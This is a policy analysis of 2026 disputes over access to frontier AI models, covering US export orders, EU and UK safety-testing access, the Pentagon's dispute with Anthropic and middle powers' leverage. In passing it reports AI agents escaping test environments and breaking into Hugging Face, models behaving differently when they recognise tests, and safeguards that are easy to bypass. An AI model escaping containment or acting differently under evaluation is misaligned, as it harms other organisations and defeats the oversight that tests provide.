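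None of them fits well. The user never receives the weights. An answer might contain controlled information, such as a design for a weapon component, and sending it abroad would be an export. But that would justify requiring a licence only for such answers, not for ordinary ones such as help with a cover letter. If the export is the capability, the rules have to cover a service. Since 2009, the bureau had taken the view that a company renting out computing capacity over the internet provides a service outside the regulations, as long as it does not also send the customer controlled software or technology.

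The government can reasonably argue that giving someone access to a model is an export. Officials and courts accepted long ago that exports can be intangible, as Hoefer notes of the 1990s disputes over encryption software. Someone who can query Mythos freely gets much of the benefit of owning it, and may be able to train a copy on its answers. Lutnick's letter explicitly mentions deemed exports, which suggests that the department saw access to the model as similar to receiving controlled technical knowledge. Reddie considers it debatable whether existing law supports that reading.

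The order may also be unconstitutional. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers computer source code. That ruling did not settle whether it also covers a model's answers or a company's decision to provide them. Anthropic complied with the order instead of challenging it in court, so the government's theory remains untested.

The rules are also inconsistent in whom they restrict. They include a category for the weights of advanced models, which the department is not currently enforcing. That category has not covered open-weight models, because nobody can control the spread of a file that anyone may download. A foreign ministry could therefore have kept running an open model in June while losing access to a safer one hosted on the developer's own machines.

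Most of this argument does not apply to a site such as Stargate UAE, because the weights have to leave the United States, which is much closer to the kind of transfer export law was written for. A country that insists on hosting a foreign model at home may get faster service and more control over its data, but it also gives the developer's government a stronger legal basis for stopping the next shipment.

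Even if the law does apply, officials need a standard for deciding which models to restrict, and Hoefer distinguishes two. Under the first, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary could already do with other tools. Anthropic made this argument when it pointed to GPT-5.5. Under the second, the government restricts any model that has a sensitive ability, however common that ability has become. The second standard is simpler to administer and allows action before the harm spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

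A foreign partner would much prefer the first standard, because the partner could then predict which services were at risk. CAISI already measures what models can do without their safeguards. But the government had published nothing that linked a test result to a restriction, so a partner could not tell whether a model it was about to buy would still be available the following week.

### ENISA gets Mythos 5 after its successor appears

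The June order complicated ENISA's negotiations, and foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain after Washington eased the order. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. AISI was in a better position and was testing Mythos 5 by late July.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. There is no direct evidence that the threat of enforcement under the AI Act helped. The Commission's power to enforce the Act against model developers began on 2 August, before it confirmed ENISA's access but two months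 after the offer to ENISA.

By then ENISA's version was no longer the latest. tbreak reported that Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only for a set of American organisations, and had said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The Commission confirmed that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1. The negotiation took five months, which is too slow when the developer replaces its model after three.

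AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, so Britain lost a form of access that its neighbours had never had. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, IT Pro reported. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the refusal in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, but added that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

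### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted time to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* explains this reasoning more fully. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment.

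The evidence about this episode varies in strength:

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release | Letter from AISI's director | Documented |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release | The same letter, and a Cabinet Office statement | Documented |
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to wait for a US review | Unnamed American and British officials | Reported |
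| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | The timing, and press accounts that neither side has confirmed | Inferred |
| Washington withdrew the request | The Telegraph, without comment from the White House or the companies | Reported |
| AISI was testing the latest generation of models in October | Britain's AI minister | Documented |

Politico described the request as a sequence for testing, with American officials first and partners afterwards. AISI could still test a model before its release if the American review finished early enough. If the review used up all the time before the launch, the effect on Britain would be the same as a ban. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* goes beyond the evidence when it calls the request a ban and says that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1.

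That could explain how AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in early September, before the public could use it, and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June. Those tests seem to conflict with the senior official's statement to Politico that American review had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The American review of those models may have ended in time, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* connects the request with models that the two companies released on 22 September, but it is not known whether AISI saw those in advance.

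Anthropic may also have been cautious for its own reasons after AISI's tests of Mythos 5 went wrong in July. This does not fully explain the refusal, because similar American organisations got Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was coordinating wider access with the US government.

Washington's security argument deserves some weight. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software is dangerous to anyone who has not fixed them, and each extra organisation that holds the model is another place it could leak from. Washington can reasonably want to give the people who defend American networks a few weeks' head start.

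But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and they have to prepare for the same release. AISI had also shown in April that it could turn early access into public advice within days. A short American lead would do Britain little harm if AISI could begin during the review or had a guaranteed period afterwards. The British government did not argue this in public. It replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was still working closely with Washington and the companies.

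Britain lobbied in private. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision on Britain's testing of AI models, and a Reuters article in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), repeated the account. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

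"Retain" was a careful choice of word because ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* points out. Narayan named only one model that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not among the companies in Politico's report, so this example does not show that the two companies in that report had resumed giving AISI access. Better evidence came in November, when AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it.

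Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Neither government has published an agreement that would stop Washington from making the same request again.

The request had no known legal force, which in some ways makes it more worrying for a partner than the June order. A company can challenge a written order and a foreign government can protest against it, but a request can take effect without anyone admitting to it. A developer that needs export licences, federal contracts and official goodwill also has good reasons to agree. AISI's director could tell Parliament that Mythos 5.1 had not arrived, but Britain learned the probable reason from a newspaper.

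### Europe's questions to the developers

Meanwhile, on 29 August, four weeks after its powers under the AI Act took effect, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked leading developers about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The requests are legally binding, and a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

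*KI-Angriffe* (finanzen.at, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies that she did not identify. By then the Commission had a more urgent concern, because both American developers had disclosed over the summer that agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. In the worst case, two OpenAI models produced more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

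Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the first questions about these incidents came in October. Virkkunen said on the record that both companies were sent more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her explanation that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

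Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it regulates models on the EU market and the agents escaped during tests. A Commission official said the rules do not apply to testing itself but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to the first court battles over the Act.

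If the Act covers only models on sale in Europe, an American export order that keeps a model off the European market also puts it beyond the Act's reach. The Commission would then have the least power over the models that the US government considers most dangerous. Under the official's reading, the Commission could still demand answers about an unreleased model, but only after it had done damage in Europe.

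On 4 December Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that formal probes could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

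### Goodwill and legal power

Britain got more early access than the EU, and got it sooner. AISI's expertise secured it access to Mythos Preview in April, although no law required Anthropic to provide it. When access became doubtful in September, Britain could also appeal to Washington as a close ally, and the reported reversal came within three weeks of the first report. ENISA took five months to obtain a model, and Anthropic had already released a newer one by then.

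The EU has more power than Britain after an agent escapes. Britain can ask the developer for an explanation, but the Commission can require one and fine a company that misleads it, even when relations are poor. Britain's method depends on staying on good terms with both the developer and the US government. Pressing either too hard would put that at risk, which may be why British ministers played down the September request.

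Neither position was strong enough to obtain Mythos 5.1 in September. A developer caught between the two governments would almost certainly obey the American one. Refusing access under the AI Act risks a fine, while wilfully breaking American export law is a crime that can send executives to prison for up to 20 years. The developer's staff and most of its computers are also in the United States.

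The June order shows that a home government can withdraw its consent within an afternoon, even after partners have built services around the model. So even a partner that has agreed on every term with the developer has no assurance of supply unless the US government has also promised it.

Using this power has drawbacks for the US government. Its June order cut off American customers along with foreign ones, and alarmed the buyers its export programme was trying to attract. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use its leverage. Cohere sells an alternative to American models and stood to gain from that alarm. The European Commission, which had been waiting for Mythos, said the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty.

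## Who sets the limits on use when the state is the customer?

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models, saying publicly that one of their safeguards was too easy to get around. Four months earlier, the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) had complained that Anthropic's limits on military use were too strict. In that earlier dispute, the government was the customer and had much more bargaining power than Anthropic. It could change suppliers, forbid its contractors to use Anthropic's Claude models in their work for it, and threaten to compel the company to serve it.

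### The contract and its two limits

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out most of the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that these models refuse less often when they handle classified material. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho), three other American developers received contracts of the same size.

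Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

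In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for its own staff. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

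In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have undercut a department-wide policy.

The dispute worsened when an Anthropic executive commented to one of the department's software suppliers about Claude's use in an overseas mission, which press reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The department took the remark as a sign that Anthropic might object during combat. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the law or the morality of the mission. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

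### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other vendors and would never give any of them a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because he would be forcing Anthropic to supply a model as essential while also labelling it too dangerous to use.

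Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The department would keep using Claude for up to six months while it switched to a replacement. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day.

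The formal designation of 3 March was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It kept Anthropic out of the department's systems and out of contractors' work for the department. The talks continued, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract wording and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

### Two laws, two rulings

The department had acted under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. Judge Lin suspended the measures in late March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The statute before her concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that this did not describe a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public,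 and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The department could still buy from other suppliers.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the designation under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges said they had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

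The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same negotiations. Lin thought that officials who were still close to a deal on 4 March could not have seen Anthropic as a saboteur, so they must have punished it for its public statements. The majority in Washington reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept negotiating, so the cause was Anthropic's refusal of the contract term. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority also accepted the department's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow review of each system that used Claude.

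The courts also considered the factual question of how much control Anthropic had. Anthropic argued that it loses all access to a model once the department deploys it, according to Miller and Swift's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (2026), and Lin found this undisputed. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or alter a deployed model, and the department tests each new model before approving it. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the appeals court thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates.

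The remaining worry is therefore about the next version of Claude. Lin observed that the government never explained why its own testing would miss a hidden restriction. That criticism is fair, but testing gives limited assurance because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. The majority also cited government users whose requests Claude had refused. One example in the record was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

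Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label, even if its restrictions were lawful and it applied them in good faith. National Law Review points out that the majority's reasoning could extend to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, because it could also "deny" the government a service.

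On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the ban on Claude in the department's work remains in force, though other federal agencies may still buy it.

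### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic had insisted on two of the three. OpenAI argues that its contract protects them better than Anthropic's did.

The contract wording OpenAI published is weaker than the list. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic would not sign. The ban on letting the system direct autonomous weapons by itself applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because the department writes its own policy, it could relax that policy and perhaps the limit too. OpenAI says the contract refers to today's laws and policies and would hold even if they changed. But the only dated policy in the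 published passage is a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites for its testing requirements. It is unclear whether the rule on human control is also fixed to today's policy.

OpenAI and the department tightened the surveillance clause within days. The original barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraints. On 2 March they added that nobody may intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. American agencies can often buy such data without a warrant, so the new sentence may forbid something the law allows. This partly addresses Amodei's objection that the law has not kept up. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

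OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the models. They run only in the cloud, not on *edge devices* (computers inside equipment such as drones). OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model, and can update it. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the department. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

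The cloud-only rule hinders the use of weapons that have to work without a data connection. It does less to hinder weapons that stay connected, or software that picks targets at headquarters and sends them to the field. OpenAI is confident that its contract, its filters and existing law would together prevent such uses.

Amodei criticized the safeguards in a memo to his staff, written hours after Anthropic lost the department's business to OpenAI and leaked in March. He called them "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about them. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the department to offer every developer the same terms.

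### Who can enforce a limit, and who can remove it?

A contractual promise, a software safeguard and a person on site can all help enforce the same limit on use, but they fail in different ways.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | How the developer would learn of a breach | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The developer, by suing or ending the contract | From the customer, a contractor or the press | Both sides, by amending the contract |
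| Refusals trained into the model | The model declines without anyone acting | It may never learn, if it cannot see the prompts | The developer, by training another version |
| Filters that the developer runs | The developer, immediately | From the filters' own alerts | The developer, by choice or under pressure |
| Cleared staff | Staff can object and report, but cannot overrule an officer | At first hand, for the work they may see | The department, by ending their access, or the developer, by recalling them |

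Anthropic relied mainly on the contract to limit use. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an analyst had used Claude to follow Americans, the company would probably have learned of it from the press, if at all.

OpenAI's filters can act while the system is in use, which makes them harder to ignore. But they examine only requests and answers, not the purpose behind them. A request to match phone records with addresses may look the same whether it is part of a lawful foreign investigation or domestic surveillance. Staff with security clearances can supply some of the missing context, but they depend on the department for those clearances and may not be free to tell their own managers what they saw.

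The outcome is odd given the department's stated objection that no company should hold a veto over the military. The department excluded a supplier that cannot change its models once they are deployed, and signed with OpenAI, which can change its filters at any time. Under the appeals court's reading of "manipulate", OpenAI's safety stack might also count as a supply chain risk. The department may trust OpenAI more, or it may expect the filters never to block anything it wants to do. Neither side has published evidence that would show which explanation is right.

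These limits also no longer apply if the department switches to another model, and it now has plenty to choose from. By 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. Google made its agreement even though 600 employees had signed a letter against giving in. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that the contract's vague wording leaves the Pentagon free to do whatever it wants.

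### OpenAI's principles

In July OpenAI extended its approach to all its national security and law enforcement work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduces principles that the company drew up with help from David Kris, a national security expert, and after listening sessions with employees. The principles cover current and future partnerships, including the one with the department. At the time, OpenAI was expanding its cyber-defence work with allies, and in the previous month it had made agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, four European countries and EU institutions.

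The announcement describes the three red lines as "contractual restrictions" but leaves out the qualifications in the contract. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also leaves them out, reporting that OpenAI bars the military from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Someone who read only the principles would think the limit on weapons is stricter than it is in the published clause. A company can also change its own principles unilaterally, but it needs the customer's agreement to change a contract.

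The principles are still useful to allied governments. A ministry in Tokyo or Warsaw can quote them as a written standard when it negotiates, and can see from them which uses OpenAI expects to refuse.

### Who should decide?

The government's best argument rests on democratic authority, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and Congress and the courts already set limits on what the military may do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in an April post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". If each of a dozen suppliers added its own rules, a commander would need to know which model each system used before giving an order.

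Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of essential technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it understandably alarmed people who plan for missile attacks.

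Anthropic accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but defended setting limits on the grounds that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. An aircraft maker can set a maximum speed without taking over the air force's decisions. Amodei presented the limit on autonomous weapons in much the same way, as a judgement about what current models can do reliably. This argument should weaken as models improve, so a possible compromise is to lift the limit once a model passes tests that both sides have agreed on.

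Surveillance is different because a more capable model makes the problem worse. Anthropic was objecting to a use that might be legal. It can argue that "lawful" is a poor standard when the law predates the technology and the department's own lawyers decide first, often in secret, what the law allows. Berry, Bennett and colleagues (2026) go further in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, arguing that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices as expression. The counterargument is that filling gaps in surveillance law is Congress's job, and that a company with different values could equally refuse uses that most voters support.

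Hardly anyone disputes that Anthropic may decline to sell, or that the department may buy elsewhere, which Amodei had offered to help it do. The disagreement is mainly over whether the government may also bar a supplier from other companies' military work because the supplier would not change its terms. The department replies that Claude was built into contractors' systems, so dropping its own contract would not have removed the model.

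Congress could set some of these limits for every supplier at once. OpenAI supports legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk uses. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But the annual defence bill, which often carries such rules, had stalled. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported in October that the House passed its version in July and that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war with Iran.

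### What a willing competitor changed

At the start of 2026 the department lacked a good alternative to Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael has since called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. Claude was already part of Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that Palantir supplies, and other contractors had built the model into their products. Dropping Anthropic without a replacement would have hurt the department during active operations.

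OpenAI's signature made the department's threat to leave believable, but moving its systems would still take months, which probably explains why Michael was still exchanging drafts with Amodei five days after the public break. The department's bargaining position improved with each system it moved, and by 10 September it had shifted about 90% of its classified work. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. But an official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes with Claude, and blamed the difference partly on the military platform's lack of AI agents.

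Losing the contract, worth at most $100 million a year, would not alone have put much pressure on Anthropic. The designation was far more threatening, because Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 as contractors and other customers backed away. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. Besides improving its own fallback, the department had therefore made Anthropic's worse, which few ordinary customers could do to a supplier.

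The damage seems to have been smaller than Anthropic feared, partly because Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude, and the appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. A developer with that much private business can refuse a government much more easily than one that depends on defence contracts.

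OpenAI may have got better terms because of the timing. The department wanted a replacement that week, and it accepted cloud-only supply, OpenAI's own filters and, three days later, a stricter surveillance clause. OpenAI's position has probably weakened since. Its last resort is to end the contract, which mattered more when the department had no alternative. Google and xAI are now also cleared for classified work, so the department could carry on without OpenAI.

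A limit that only one developer defends is therefore fragile. OpenAI says several other frontier developers broadly share its red lines. If all of them had insisted on the same clause in February, Hegseth could not have pointed to other vendors. But each had a reason to sign first, and an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could have broken competition law.

The government kept some access to Anthropic's technology because it wanted the Mythos model. Lin noted that officials were discussing Mythos with Anthropic within weeks of the designation, and cited news reports that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity teams across the American public sector, through a government section of Amazon's cloud. Anthropic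 chooses which teams qualify. Some participants in an earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months.

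## How can a weaker partner improve its terms?

Few customers could pressure a developer the way the US Department of Defense pressured Anthropic. To get better terms, an Australian or Kenyan ministry needs something that a developer or the US government wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. It also needs a contract that preserves this advantage after it has paid.

### Energy, sites and capital

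Energy may give middle powers (countries with economic weight that are not superpowers) more leverage than any other input to AI. Chatham House thinks electricity could be the main limit on AI by 2030, even in the United States. The Gulf states have cheap fuel, while Canada, Finland and Sweden have cool climates that reduce the energy a data centre needs.

The research organisation Forethought recommends that weaker partners offer developers secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It adds that these sites would give a developer more bargaining power with its own government. That may give the US government a reason to refuse export licences for the chips.

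A government's leverage from granting grid connections is greatest before construction starts, so a connection it has not yet granted gives it more bargaining power than a finished data centre.

A developer can find capital elsewhere more easily. Five American technology companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The EU and its member states have offered up to €10 billion of public money for "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. Forethought suggests that governments buy shares in developers once the companies are listed, in return for guaranteed access. But shares normally carry votes and dividends without any right to the product, so a government would have to negotiate access before buying them. SoftBank got exclusive sales rights from its partnership with OpenAI, but no training know-how.

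### A large market, and buyers who act together

EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for gigafactories. Brookings points out that governments have already budgeted for this spending, so they could direct some of it towards AI without new taxes or borrowing.

A large market also helps a government regulate companies, but only those that want to sell there. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels research institute CEPS, gives an example. Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights.

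Forethought expects heavy use of frontier AI to protect a country, because a developer would lose more by cutting it off. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also see adopting frontier AI as the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. But heavy use also makes the country more dependent on the developer. A country that provides 2% of a developer's revenue but runs its whole tax system on that developer's model would suffer far more than the developer if the partnership ended.

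Buying together helps most when computing power is scarce. Suppose a developer can serve four countries, five want the service, and each deal would be worth 100. A country that holds out alone for better terms loses its place to the fifth, so the developer can keep nearly all of the 400 that the four deals are worth. If the five negotiate as a group and neither side has another option, an equal split gives the developer 200 and each country 40. With enough capacity for all five, each would get 50 whether it bargained alone or in the group. In practice, the developer usually has another option, because American companies would take much of the spare capacity.

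A buying group can also fall apart if the US government or a developer offers one member a better deal. Brookings proposes that members receive rights to shared computing and technology in proportion to their contributions, and lose benefits if they stop contributing. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

Brookings contrasts two European precedents. Airbus was a company with its own balance sheet and binding orders from its first customers. Gaia-X, which was meant to give Europe its own cloud and data network, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. A buying group would need binding orders too, and these could conflict with World Trade Organization rules against favouring some suppliers in public purchasing. Brookings thinks governments should use the security exceptions to those rules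 more.

### Suppliers that chipmakers cannot replace

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. South Korea makes much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Japan supplies materials and equipment. In theory, these countries could halt the American AI industry.

ASML has given the Netherlands much less influence than this suggests. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj argues that the company gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls, and even attracted more American pressure. The United States could escalate in other areas, such as security, finance and trade. American export rules also cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology, so the Dutch government does not have sole control over what ASML sells.

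A country that uses its control over a key supply as leverage can also lose that control. After Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea built up its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). If a country banned exports of EUV machines, ASML would also lose its largest customers, and the supply of chips would eventually shrink for everyone, including the country that imposed the ban.

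Brookings therefore advises against using these positions as threats and hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on all sides. Using them to make offers may be more practical. Chatham House recommends that countries exchange their special capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models. For example, a memory maker could promise early deliveries to a developer's chip supplier, which would cost much less than a boycott. A country must also keep its best companies if it is to have anything to offer. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British company DeepMind, for a little over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain and recommends powers to block such sales.

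### Testing expertise

Britain gained its access mostly by finding faults that developers wanted to fix. A good testing team costs far less than a data centre, and the team's knowledge doesn't belong to any one supplier.

Expertise persuades developers, but it has less effect on a developer's home government that wants to see models first. When Britain's AISI did not get to review Mythos 5.1, British officials feared that only Washington would review frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A group of institutes might be harder to ignore. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). The agreement could give Canada more to offer developers, but it does not commit any developer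 to supply a model.

### Open-weight models and Chinese suppliers

An open-weight model's value in a negotiation depends on how far it lags the best closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A model that far behind is a good fallback for a ministry that summarises documents, but a cyber-defence agency may find even four months too long. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, was still significantly below the newest frontier models.

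A country can keep an open model it has already downloaded, but it cannot count on getting the next one. Leicht warns that Chinese developers may stop publishing their best models once other countries rely on them. The country also has to do its own testing of an open model. CEPS cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 easy to bypass.

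Buying directly from China is a stronger threat, but it has greater drawbacks. Forethought argues that middle powers will find it hard to guarantee access to American technology unless they could credibly turn to China, which ultimately means threatening to sell chips and chipmaking equipment there instead. It acknowledges that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Japan and South Korea would find it especially hard to make the threat believable because they depend on American military protection.

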